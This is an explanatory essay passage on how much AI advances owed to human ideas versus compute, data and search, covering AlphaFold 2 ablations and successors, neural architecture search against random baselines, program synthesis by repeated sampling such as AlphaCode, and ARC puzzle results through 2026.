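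Jumper and colleagues also trained versions of the network without particular components. Some components can stand in for each other, which the commentary *Starting at Go* overlooks when it concludes that many mechanisms contribute in a way that largely adds up to the whole. AlQuraishi was shocked that removing invariant point attention, the part of the design that had attracted the most outside interest, made almost no difference. Removing recycling alone also did little in his reading, but removing both caused a considerable drop. He may understate recycling, which Jumper and colleagues say "contributes markedly to accuracy". Both components refine a draft structure, so a network without one can still use the other. The two kinds of triangle update can also stand in for each other, since networks with only one kind still produced accurate structures, although the combination was better.

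Researchers can also remove components by switching them off after training. Hayes and Krishnan (2025) did this in *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*. They tested OpenFold, an open-source reproduction of AlphaFold 2, on 154 proteins that it normally predicts well, and measured the loss in TM-score, which rates the accuracy of the overall shape from 0 to 1.

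| Change to the trained network | Effect on TM-score |
|---|---|
| Skip triangle attention | Minimal for most proteins |
| Keep only the attention that compares related sequences at each position | Median loss of 0.089 |
| Skip the transition layers for pairs | Median loss of 0.765 |
| Skip the transition layers for the alignment | Median loss of 0.829 |

The second row supports the view that evolutionary information contributes most to the accuracy of the predictions. The last two rows need more careful interpretation, because removing a component shows how much the finished system depends on it, which can differ greatly from how much the idea behind it improved the system. Transition layers are ordinary components of nearly every network of this type, and nobody regards them as AlphaFold 2's main insight. Removing them ruins the prediction because all the other layers were trained to work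 with them. A network trained without them from the start might do much better than one that loses them after training.

### Insight, data or compute

AlphaFold 2 did not need an exceptional amount of compute to train. Jumper and colleagues trained each model for about 11 days on 64 of Google's specialised chips (128 cores), while AlphaZero had used 5,000 chips of an earlier generation to generate its games. Even if the chips ran at peak speed throughout, each run took at most about 7 × 10^21 operations, or some 2% of what GPT-3 took in the same year.

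Extra compute at prediction time also did little to improve accuracy. During the contest, the team ran the network several times with different samples from each alignment and combined the results, which made prediction eight times slower. They later found that accuracy was nearly or exactly the same without this step and usually left it out.

These figures leave out the experiments behind the design, and AlQuraishi's remarks about trial and error in 2018 suggest there were many. Yet after reading the full method, he concluded that DeepMind had not won by brute-force scale. He praised "conceptual innovations that have nothing to do with compute power" and careful software engineering that made scale unnecessary. He estimated that university groups would have needed at least five or six years to reach the same point.

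His own forecasts show how hard such advances are to predict from a trend. In 2018 he expected a median score between 70 and 90 by 2022, and scores above 90 for most proteins only in the late 2020s. AlphaFold 2 reached that level in 2020. By then he considered the problem solved for single protein chains without unusual features and thought most of the remaining work was engineering, but he still regarded the process of folding as an open scientific question.

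The ideas would have been useless without data that other people had collected. AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental structures that then covered around 100,000 different proteins. If each protein had taken one person only three months, the archive would represent 25,000 years of work. DeepMind could not have replaced this data by using more chips, because no computer could generate reliable structures before AlphaFold.

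The amount of data needed depends in turn on the design. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) retrained AlphaFold 2's architecture on deliberately limited sets of proteins and found that it still generalised well. Jumper and colleagues likewise credit the built-in geometry with making the network learn far more efficiently from a limited archive. On this evidence, the design made it possible to extract much more from the archive than earlier methods had, using a modest amount of compute, and that is insight in the sense used here. But much of what it extracted came from other people's experiments and from evolution's long search.

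### Predictors without the special parts

Later systems have dropped or simplified several components that looked essential in 2021. ESMFold, which Meta researchers released in 2022, replaces alignments with a language model trained to fill in missing amino acids in millions of protein sequences. To do this well, the model has to learn which positions vary together, so its parameters come to hold much of the information that AlphaFold 2 gets from alignments. DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 still uses alignments but, according to Abramson (2024), processes them in four simple blocks, where AlphaFold 2 had 48 elaborate ones.

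Apple's *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest, removing the alignments, the pair representation and the triangle updates, and keeping only the standard transformer blocks also used in language models and image generators. The model starts from random atomic positions and moves them step by step towards a structure, guided by the same kind of protein language model as ESMFold. It has no built-in rule that a rotated protein is the same protein, and learns this from randomly rotated examples.

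| System | Alignments | Pair representation | Mean TM-score, CAMEO22 | Mean TM-score, CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | No | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | No | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | No | No | 0.803 | 0.611 |

SimpleFold scores within 0.03 of AlphaFold 2 on CAMEO22, the easier of the two test sets. On the proteins from the 2020 contest, it beats ESMFold but trails AlphaFold 2 by 0.125. Larger versions of SimpleFold do better, especially on the harder proteins, although the largest was also trained on about four times as many structures as the others.

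This resembles Sutton's pattern, in which a general method with more data and compute catches up with a specialised one, except that most of SimpleFold's training data came from specialised systems. Its largest version trained on about 9 million structures, of which only some 160,000 came from experiments and the rest were predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. Similarly, the chess network that learned from Stockfish's scores could play well without searching because Stockfish had already searched to produce those scores. SimpleFold shows that a predictor can do without the specialised modules once their output exists in bulk, but it is weak evidence that DeepMind could have done without them in 2020.

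*New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, May 2026) reports on an open atlas from ESMFold2 that greatly enlarges the range of proteins with a predicted structure.

### Thousands of predictions per protein

Search is being used again for a harder problem, predicting how several protein chains fit together. The version of AlphaFold 2 for such complexes makes 25 predictions by default. For CASP in 2022, Björn Wallner of Linköping University wrote AFsample, which makes about 6,000. It switches off random parts of the network to vary the predictions, changes some other settings, and submits the predictions that the network scores highest. The average accuracy of the contact surfaces, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.41 to 0.55, enough to put AFsample among the top entries.

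That is a substantial gain with no new network, but it took a lot of compute. Going from 25 predictions to 6,000 takes about eight doublings, so each doubling added less than 0.02 on average, even if the extra predictions account for the whole gain.

Complexes probably benefit from sampling because alignments contain less information about them. An antibody and the virus protein it binds have not evolved together for long, so there may be no paired mutations to show where they touch. The network's first prediction is then often wrong, so more predictions help. For single chains with good alignments, the first prediction is usually right, which would explain why DeepMind's eightfold repetition had added so little.

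Generating candidates is also easier than choosing among them. For the 2024 contest, a program called MassiveFold produced up to about 8,000 predictions per target, and the organisers gave them to all the teams, but choosing the best one remained a major bottleneck. A predicted structure cannot be checked quickly the way a proof checker verifies a SAT solver's result, and the confidence score used instead can rank a wrong structure first. On antibodies, the most successful team did not use AlphaFold as its main prediction method.

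The latest contest, which ended in Rome in November 2026, again rewarded a combination of learned predictors and search. According to 毛 and 杨 (2026), *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for China's Xinhua news agency, a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single chains and complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, widens the search for evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel on a supercomputer, and selects among the candidate structures. The report relies on the supercomputing centre's own account and does not compare the result with what a smaller computer would have achieved, so it is unknown how much the extra candidates contributed to the win.

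*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how well general-purpose coding agents, which are language models that write and run their own programs, could predict protein structures within a fixed time. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, and far worse without it. They were also barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts, so more attempts would help little unless something else chose among them.

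## Neural architecture search compared with random choice

People designed AlphaFold 2's network. In neural architecture search, a program does part of that job by generating designs, training them and keeping the most accurate. Researchers can measure what the program adds by comparing it with a random-search baseline, which picks designs at random from the same search space.

### What the program searches

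Most of this research used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. Image networks consist mainly of convolution layers, which detect small patterns anywhere in the picture, and pooling layers, which shrink it. A designer has to choose the type and size of each layer and which earlier layers feed into it.

Even a modest network allows an enormous number of designs. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, considered networks of 12 layers with six possible operations for each. Any of the 66 pairs of layers could be connected or not, which gives

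6^12 × 2^66 ≈ 1.6 × 10^29

designs.

In *Neural Architecture Search*, Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018) divide every method into a search space, a search strategy for choosing the next design to try, and performance estimation for judging how good each design is. Estimation is the field's verifier and uses the most compute, since the obvious way to judge a design is to train it.

### How ideas made the search cheaper

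Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used a small network called a controller to generate network designs one choice at a time. They trained each design and rewarded the controller according to its accuracy, so the controller learned to favour choices that had led to accurate designs. The search covered 12,800 designs and used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for up to 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. The best design misclassified 4.47% of the test images. Zoph and Le then widened every layer by hand, which cut the error to 3.65%, just below the 3.74% of a similar network designed by people.

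The first big reduction in computation came from studying human designs. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) noticed that the best networks repeated the same small module many times. They fixed the overall layout by hand and searched only for two such modules, called cells, one that keeps the image's size and one that halves it. They stacked copies of these cells to produce a network called NASNet. The search took 2,000 GPU-days, and they estimated that it was about seven times more efficient than the earlier search after allowing for faster GPUs. When Pham and colleagues also switched from searching for whole networks to searching for cells, their search space shrank from 1.6 × 10^29 designs to 1.3 × 10^11.

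*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) kept NASNet's search space but replaced the controller with evolution. The program maintains a population of 100 trained networks. At each step it draws 25 at random, copies the most accurate with one random change, trains the copy and discards the oldest network. The search took about a week on 450 GPUs, no less compute than NASNet's search had used. The resulting network, AmoebaNet, was slightly more accurate than NASNet.

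Pham and colleagues reduced computation by much more with weight sharing. Earlier programs trained every design from scratch and then discarded its weights (its learned parameters). Their program, ENAS, trains one large network that contains all the candidate designs, so the designs can share weights. It took less than half a day on one GPU.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, avoided generating separate candidates during the search. Instead of choosing one operation for each connection, DARTS applies all of them and adds up the results, giving operation i the share

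exp(a_i) / (exp(a_1) + exp(a_2) + …)

where each a is an adjustable number. If three operations have values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. Gradient descent adjusts these values along with the network's weights, and at the end DARTS keeps the operations with the largest shares. A later gradient-based method, GDAS, brought the search below four GPU-hours, as *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) reports. Its fastest version searched for only one of the two cells and used a fixed, hand-designed version of the other. That version was also more accurate than the one that searched for both.

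| Method | GPU-days of search | Error without CutOut | Error with CutOut | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 22,400 | 3.65% | – | – |
| NASNet | 2,000 | 3.41% | 2.65% | Repeated cells |
| AmoebaNet | 3,150 | 3.34% | 2.55% (a later variant) | Evolution instead of a controller |
| ENAS | 0.45 | 3.54% | 2.89% | Shared weights |
| DARTS | 4 | – | 2.76% | Gradient descent on the design |
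| GDAS | Under 0.17 | – | 2.82% | Faster gradient search, one cell fixed by hand |

CutOut, a training trick that blanks out a random square in each picture, lowered NASNet's error by 0.76 percentage points. Without CutOut, NASNet's error was only 0.24 points lower than that of Zoph and Le's network, although NASNet was less than a tenth the size.

In three years, the compute needed for a search fell more than 100,000-fold, mostly because of people's ideas. The published figures leave out some computation, such as the extra GPU-day DARTS needed to choose among the results of four searches.

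### Three tests against random choice

The inventors of these methods had compared them with random choice, but the comparisons were often weak. Pham and colleagues trained only one random pair of cells, which had an error of 6.77%, and concluded that their search was crucial. Liu and colleagues compared their method with the best of 24 random designs, which had an error of 3.29%.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about the same computing budget as DARTS. One version used early stopping to cover more than 700 random designs. It trained them briefly, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this until few were left. Another version used weight sharing. It trained one large network by activating a different random design for each batch of images, then used the shared weights to score thousands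 of random designs. The best design from each of four trials was then fully trained.

| Method | GPU-days | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 24 random designs (Liu and colleagues) | 4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% |

DARTS's advantage over the best random search was 0.07 points, less than the variation between training runs. This comparison slightly favors random search, because Li and Talwalkar tuned its settings first and its error averaged 2.92% over six repeats. On a second task, predicting the next word in a collection of news text, random search with weight sharing beat DARTS in one run and lost in another, and a network designed by people did better than either.

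These random searches still picked the best of many designs. *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) used a weaker baseline, comparing each method's chosen design with a single design drawn at random. It repeated the comparison ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices.

| Method | Average CIFAR-10 error over ten runs |
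|---|---|
| NAO | 3.14% |
| ENAS | 3.24% |
| DARTS | 3.38% |
| One random design | 3.52% |
| BayesNAS | 4.01% |

On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues' own statistical test found a real difference between random sampling and both ENAS and NAO, so their conclusion that no method significantly outperformed random sampling is too strong for that dataset. NAO's lead of 0.38 points removes about a tenth of the remaining errors, but that is a small gain from a whole search when the random design required none. On the word-prediction task, only ENAS beat random choice on average, and its lead was well within the noise.

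*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) is the broadest test, covering eight search methods and five image datasets. Each method ran eight times, and its designs were compared with eight random designs from the same search space that received the same training. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the searched designs did worse on average than the random ones. The average gain from searching was 0.14% across all 40 comparisons, and the largest gain on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points.

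### Where the knowledge was

A search may barely beat random choice because nearly every design in the space is good, or because the search misses the few that are much better. Researchers have found evidence of both.

Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random designs from the search space that DARTS uses. The designs' error rates averaged 2.97%, and the worst was 3.82%. Replacing the available operations with ones chosen to be worse raised the average error by only 0.18 percentage points. Changing the random seed alone moved a design's error by 0.13 points on average, enough to reorder much of the ranking.

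People had already made the search easier by designing a good search space. Zoph and colleagues chose operations that were common in successful networks and fixed the overall layout themselves. They found random search only slightly worse than their controller, a smaller gap than Zoph and Le had seen in an earlier, less constrained space. They took this as a sign that the new space was well constructed.

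The training recipe contained more of the knowledge. Yang and colleagues trained eight random designs in several ways, from a plain procedure to one with every common trick, including CutOut and longer training. Accuracy differed by more than three points between the simplest recipe and the fullest. With the best recipe, one random design came within 0.25 points of the best published result. The outcome was similar on the word-prediction task, where Zoph and Le's search had produced a network that beat the LSTM, a design from 1997. Within a year, other researchers had trained LSTMs that beat the searched network with less than half the parameters.

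Yu and colleagues tested whether the searches were also missing better designs, using a catalogue of 423,624 small networks whose accuracy was already known. The best network in the catalogue scored 95.06%, while the best that ENAS found in ten runs scored 92.54% and ranked 96,939th. Ten networks picked at random would have a 93% chance of including one better than ENAS's best.

Weight sharing, which cut the computation needed for a search by a factor of a thousand, also caused much of this failure. A single set of weights shared by thousands of designs suits none of them perfectly, which makes its scores less reliable. They ordered two designs correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When Yu and colleagues gave ENAS the true accuracies instead, its best design ranked 4,610th, and its chance of beating ten random picks rose from 7% to 90%. NAO's chance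 rose from 62% to 92%.

Other tests of weight sharing gave mixed results. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) found that in one search space, weight sharing beat random search only 61% of the time when both had the same time limit. Across all the paper's search spaces, evolution was more reliable. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) compared an efficient search with 15 to 30 random designs that ran at nearly the same speed and together took as much compute to train. The search beat the random designs by a substantial margin on some large, realistic tasks.

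### Where search clearly won

Guided search has a larger advantage over random search when the space contains more bad designs or when estimates of each design's performance are more accurate. Real and colleagues trained every candidate separately, and both evolution and a controller beat random search in five repeated experiments. They describe evolution as "random search plus selection" and acknowledge that random search might catch up if it ran for a very long time.

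AutoML-Zero, a 2020 Google project, went furthest in removing human knowledge from the search space, though people still divided each program into parts for setting up, predicting and learning. Starting from empty programs and basic mathematical operations, evolution rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way of training them. Random search was hopeless, since even on simple tasks as few as one program in 10^12 might work. With little knowledge built in, most of the effort went into rediscovering what researchers already knew, and the results were far below the state of the art.

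The searches that produced widely used results began much closer to human designs. In 2019 Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le of Google searched for a small, efficient image network, then enlarged it using a rule they devised that increases depth, width and image resolution together. The largest of the resulting EfficientNets matched the best accuracy of the time on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand classes, using about an eighth as many parameters as the previous best network. The rule also improved networks designed by people, so search accounts for only part of the gain.

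People designed the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. In 2019 David So and colleagues at Google used it as the starting point for an evolutionary search. The resulting Evolved Transformer matched the large version of the original at English–German translation with 38% fewer parameters. It did not replace the original as the standard design.

Primer, a 2021 follow-up by So's team, came from a search over the low-level operations in a Transformer's code. Most of the improvement came from two simple changes, squaring the output of one function and adding short convolutions to the attention layers. At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer needed about a third of a standard Transformer's training compute to reach the same performance, and the gain grew with scale. NVIDIA later used the squared function in its Nemotron-4 language models.

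In 2023, Google researchers published Lion, a new optimizer, or rule for updating a network's weights during training. They found it with a search that evolved the code of AdamW, the standard human-designed optimizer. Lion uses only the sign of a running average of recent gradients, so it needs less memory than AdamW. Random search did clearly worse even with four times the compute. Guided search was therefore important to the discovery, although the search started from a human invention and the researchers simplified the winning program afterwards.

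### Language models as designers

Developers now use architecture search to make finished language models cheaper to run. For Llama Nemotron Ultra, released in 2025, NVIDIA started with the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, whose basic design people had chosen. NVIDIA used a search to choose, layer by layer, what to shrink or remove, then trained the model further to restore lost quality. The resulting model has 253 billion parameters.

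Language models can also propose new designs by writing code, so they aren't limited to a fixed set of operations. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that proposes designs for linear attention, tests them and uses its analysis of the results in its next proposals. Standard attention compares every word with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length, while linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size and its computation grows only in proportion to the length. Xu and colleagues reported 105 state-of-the-art architectures from 1,773 experiments. DeltaNet and Mamba2 are both human designs, and the best of the new architectures improved on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 did.

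The earlier controls suggest caution, because the headline comparison is with human designs and doesn't show how well 1,773 random changes to DeltaNet would have done. Luck also matters more as the number of attempts grows. If all 1,773 designs were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the expected best score would still be about 3.4 standard deviations above the average. Retraining the winners with new seeds, or at a larger size, would remove much of this advantage.

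A more recent project took the second precaution. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) evaluated only 63 candidates, then retrained the best, Context-First DeltaNet, at about 1.3 billion parameters alongside three existing designs, and it still performed well. Context-First DeltaNet adds a second memory to an existing network. The new memory learns first, storing information that is useful for every query, and the original memory then learns to correct the remaining errors. The system found this specific idea about how to divide the work in about one twenty-eighth as many trials as ASI-Arch used.

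A language model's prior knowledge can help or limit the search. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) argues that language models' proposals tend to follow a narrow set of patterns from their training data. Its system therefore collects modules from existing code and uses a conventional algorithm, designed to favor variety, to choose the broad direction of each change, while the language model only fills in the details.

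In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs the search space, the step where people supplied most of the knowledge in earlier searches. Each space has 10 to 20 slots with 4 to 8 alternatives for each, so it holds between about a million and 10^18 designs. An evolutionary algorithm then searches this space, using at most 160 evaluations in the whole project. To test how much the evolutionary search adds, the study also includes a version that draws designs at random from the model's space.

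## Program synthesis: what more attempts buy

Program synthesis means automatically generating a program from a specification, which may be a description in ordinary language, a set of example inputs and outputs, or a list of conditions the program must meet. Programs break more easily than the designs in the search spaces people built for image networks, most of which worked. Changing one character can make a correct program useless. Researchers can measure the value of extra attempts by counting how many programs a system writes before one passes.

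### Why nobody tries every program

Suppose a programming language has 50 operations and a program is a chain of n of them. There are then 50^n possible programs. A computer that tests a million a second soon falls behind:

| Steps in the program | Possible programs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 5 | 310 million | 5 minutes |
| 7 | 780 billion | 9 days |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10^16 | 3,100 years |

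Older systems stayed feasible because people made the search space smaller. FlashFill, which Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft Research described in 2011, fills in spreadsheet columns from examples. If a user types "A. Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace", FlashFill turns "Grace Hopper" into "G. Hopper". Its purpose-built language mostly cuts pieces out of text, joins them and chooses between cases. FlashFill also works backwards from the output. It lists the ways to produce each piece (the "A" could be the first letter or the first capital), keeps those that fit every example, and ranks what remains.

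Sketch, which Armando Solar-Lezama presented in a 2008 thesis, fills in blanks that a programmer leaves in a program. To find the rightmost zero in a 32-bit number x, a programmer can write "not (x + ?) and (x + ?)", and Sketch finds that the blanks are 0 and 1. Two 32-bit blanks allow 1.8 × 10^19 combinations. A SAT solver finds values that work on a few inputs, a checker searches for an input where they fail, and the solver runs again with that input added. Each failure rules out many combinations at once, much as a learned clause does.

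STOKE, a Stanford system from 2013, comes closer to blind search. It takes a working program in machine code and looks for a faster one by changing, swapping and deleting instructions at random. It usually keeps changes that improve a combined score for correctness and speed, and a separate procedure then checks that the new code does the same thing as the old code. For one multiplication routine used in encryption, STOKE's code ran 1.6 times as fast as the output of a leading compiler. But the method suits short stretches of code and needs an existing program to define what counts as correct.

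### One chance in a thousand

Language models removed the need for most of this preparation. A model writes a program piece by piece and picks each piece at random according to its probabilities, so the same request can produce thousands of different programs. A verifier, such as a set of tests, then runs them. If each attempt has an independent chance p of being correct, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

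1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try succeeds independently with probability p = 0.001, ten tries produce at least one success about 1% of the time, and 1,000 tries do so about 63% of the time. A model with p = 0.01 reaches 63% after 100 tries. When p is small, raising it tenfold therefore has about the same effect as making ten times as many tries.

The formula predicts that success will rise quickly to nearly 100%, but real curves rise much more slowly because p varies between problems. The last column below shows a hypothetical test with five equal groups of problems. The chance of success per try is 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 for the first four groups, and zero for the fifth.

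| Tries per problem | Solved if p = 0.001 on every problem | Solved if p varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 | 1% | 15% |
| 100 | 10% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 55% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 73% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 80% |
| 1 million | 100% | 80% |

Between 10 and 10,000 tries, each tenfold increase adds 18 to 20 points, as one group after another becomes solvable. The next tenfold increase adds only 7 points, and tries beyond 100,000 add nothing.

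*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found the same mechanism in small language models' attempts at 128 mathematics problems. It measured the gap to certain success as the negative logarithm of the success rate. On each problem, this gap shrank exponentially with the number of attempts. For the average success rate across problems, the gap shrank only as a power of the number of attempts, because many problems had a very small chance of being solved on any one attempt. If the power is −0.3, for example, halving the gap takes about ten times as many attempts.

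### AlphaCode: up to a million programs per problem

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) applied this method to programming contests. Each contest problem describes a task in several paragraphs and gives an example or two, and the contest grades submissions on hidden tests. DeepMind's AlphaCode used language models trained on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on about 13,000 contest problems with human solutions. To vary the attempts, it wrote half in Python and half in C++, and added random hints about the problem's type and difficulty.

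AlphaCode ran every program it generated on the examples in the problem statement and discarded the roughly 99% that failed. Thousands could still remain, and Li and colleagues allowed only ten submissions, so they trained a second model to generate more test inputs and grouped programs that gave the same outputs. AlphaCode submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, because correct programs behave alike and wrong ones fail in many different ways.

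In ten simulated contests from December 2021, AlphaCode finished on average in the top 54.3%, roughly the level of the median competitor. The table shows the share of a separate set of past problems that different versions solved.

| Version | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, no training on general code | 4.5% | 7.0% | 10.5% | – |
| 1 billion, plain fine-tuning | 6.7% | 10.4% | 15.2% | 19.6% |
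| 1 billion, improved fine-tuning | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| 41 billion | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 41 billion, with grouping | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

Generating a thousand times as many samples raised the score of AlphaCode's best version by 13 points. When AlphaCode did not use the example tests to filter programs, extra samples added almost nothing, because it could not pick out the good ones.

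A million attempts would be far too few for brute force alone. The median solution in this dataset has 606 characters, and an ordinary keyboard can produce about 10^1200 strings of that length, nearly all of which the model had already excluded. The model also used the problem descriptions. When Li and colleagues simplified the wording of some problems, the share of correct samples rose from 3.0% to 15.7%, so a clearer description helped about as much as making five times as many attempts. When they changed a set of problems to ask for the opposite, the share fell from 17.1% to 0.1%.

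A program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Li and colleagues checked problems counted as solved in two earlier collections of programming problems, and found that 30% in one and 60% in the other had wrong programs that passed. They reduced this to 4% in their own collection by adding many more tests, although many passing programs were still too slow.

### Repeated sampling with and without a verifier

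In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated sampling on programming, formal proofs and mathematics, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt. One model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

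That comparison favours repeated sampling because the same tests were used to choose among the 250 attempts and to grade the final answers. A programmer fixing a new bug doesn't usually have tests that can identify the right fix.

With five attempts per bug, DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80, while the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% with one attempt for $51. With equal compute for generating answers, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered more problems than one with 70 billion on two mathematics sets and one set of formal proofs, but the larger model nearly always did better on contest programming. Eight small models from the Pythia family, trained on less code, solved no contest problems in 10,000 attempts each.

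The gains mostly disappeared on mathematics word problems, which have no automatic verifier. On one set, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But the system has to submit a single answer, and the accuracy of the most improved of three common selection methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. One of these methods takes the most frequent answer. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time and a particular wrong one 20% of the time, more attempts make the right answer less likely to be chosen. Another method, which uses a second model to score each solution, also levelled off.

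Coverage can also overstate how well a model reasons, because any correct final answer counts, however the model reached it. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the smaller Llama model's correct solutions to grade-school problems and found valid reasoning in over 90%. They did not check the weakest models, including one whose coverage on harder problems rose from 0.27% to 57% with 10,000 tries. Lucky guesses probably explain some of that rise.

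As of late 2026, coding agents run their programs, read the error messages and revise, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Each attempt costs much more than one of AlphaCode's samples but is far more likely to succeed. Making several attempts at the same task still improves the odds of success.

### The ARC puzzles, from 2020 to 2026

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated rule is applied, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles manageable. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so by that definition a high score that took a huge number of attempts would be weak evidence of intelligence.

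Johan Sokrates Wind won the first contest, in 2020, by solving about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Wind wrote 142 grid operations by hand, such as cropping, mirroring and filling in shapes, and a program searched for chains of them that reproduced the example outputs. There are about 400 million possible chains of four operations. Together, the contest's entries solved nearly half of the puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues later concluded that brute-force search could solve too many of them for the test to be a good measure of general intelligence.

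In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replaced the hand-written operations with a language model. GPT-4o wrote around 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle, and Greenblatt's system ran them on the examples and asked the model to revise the most promising ones. The system solved 43% of a semi-private set for $40,000, according to a copy of the organisers' table in *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*. Brown and colleagues note that the score rose steadily each time the number of samples was multiplied. Chollet called program search guided by a language model the most promising approach so far.

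OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% in December 2024 with six samples per puzzle. With 1,024 samples and 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5%. The extra compute halved the failures, but each doubling added only about 1.6 points. Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough and argued that no amount of compute would have brought GPT-4 to o3's level. He guessed that o3 searched over chains of reasoning much as a program search looks through possible programs, while an OpenAI researcher described it as simply a language model trained with reinforcement learning. Chollet did not consider o3 general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

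In March 2025, he and his colleagues released ARC-AGI-2, a second version designed to resist brute-force search. The public release of o3 scored about 3% on it. In that year's contest, where entries had to run offline on limited hardware, the best score was 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to the organisers' report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles for training, and Chollet and his co-authors concluded that AI reasoning still depended on how well a model's knowledge covered the task. Larger commercial models did better at a higher price. The company Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 each by adding its own software to GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

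A year later, four teams passed 85% in the offline contest, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

| System | Puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt with GPT-4o (June 2024) | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 43% | About $400 |
| o3, low compute (December 2024) | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 75.7% | About $26 |
| o3, high compute (December 2024) | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 87.5% | About $4,500 |
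| 2025 contest winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24% | $0.20 |
| Poetiq with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | ARC-AGI-2, public | 75% | Under $8 |
| 2026 contest winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% | Limited contest hardware |

The two contests allowed roughly the same computing time, so extra attempts cannot explain the rise from 24% to 91%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Several agents independently write and test programs for each puzzle, and another inspects and revises their answers. The run took up to twelve hours on four modest graphics processors. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices, including compressing a 176-billion-parameter model to fit on this hardware.

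Search without a neural network has also improved since Wind's program. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes an evolutionary search, guided by hand-written pattern detectors, that solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with 30 seconds of CPU time each. Combining this search with the 2025 contest winner raised the score to 31.5%.

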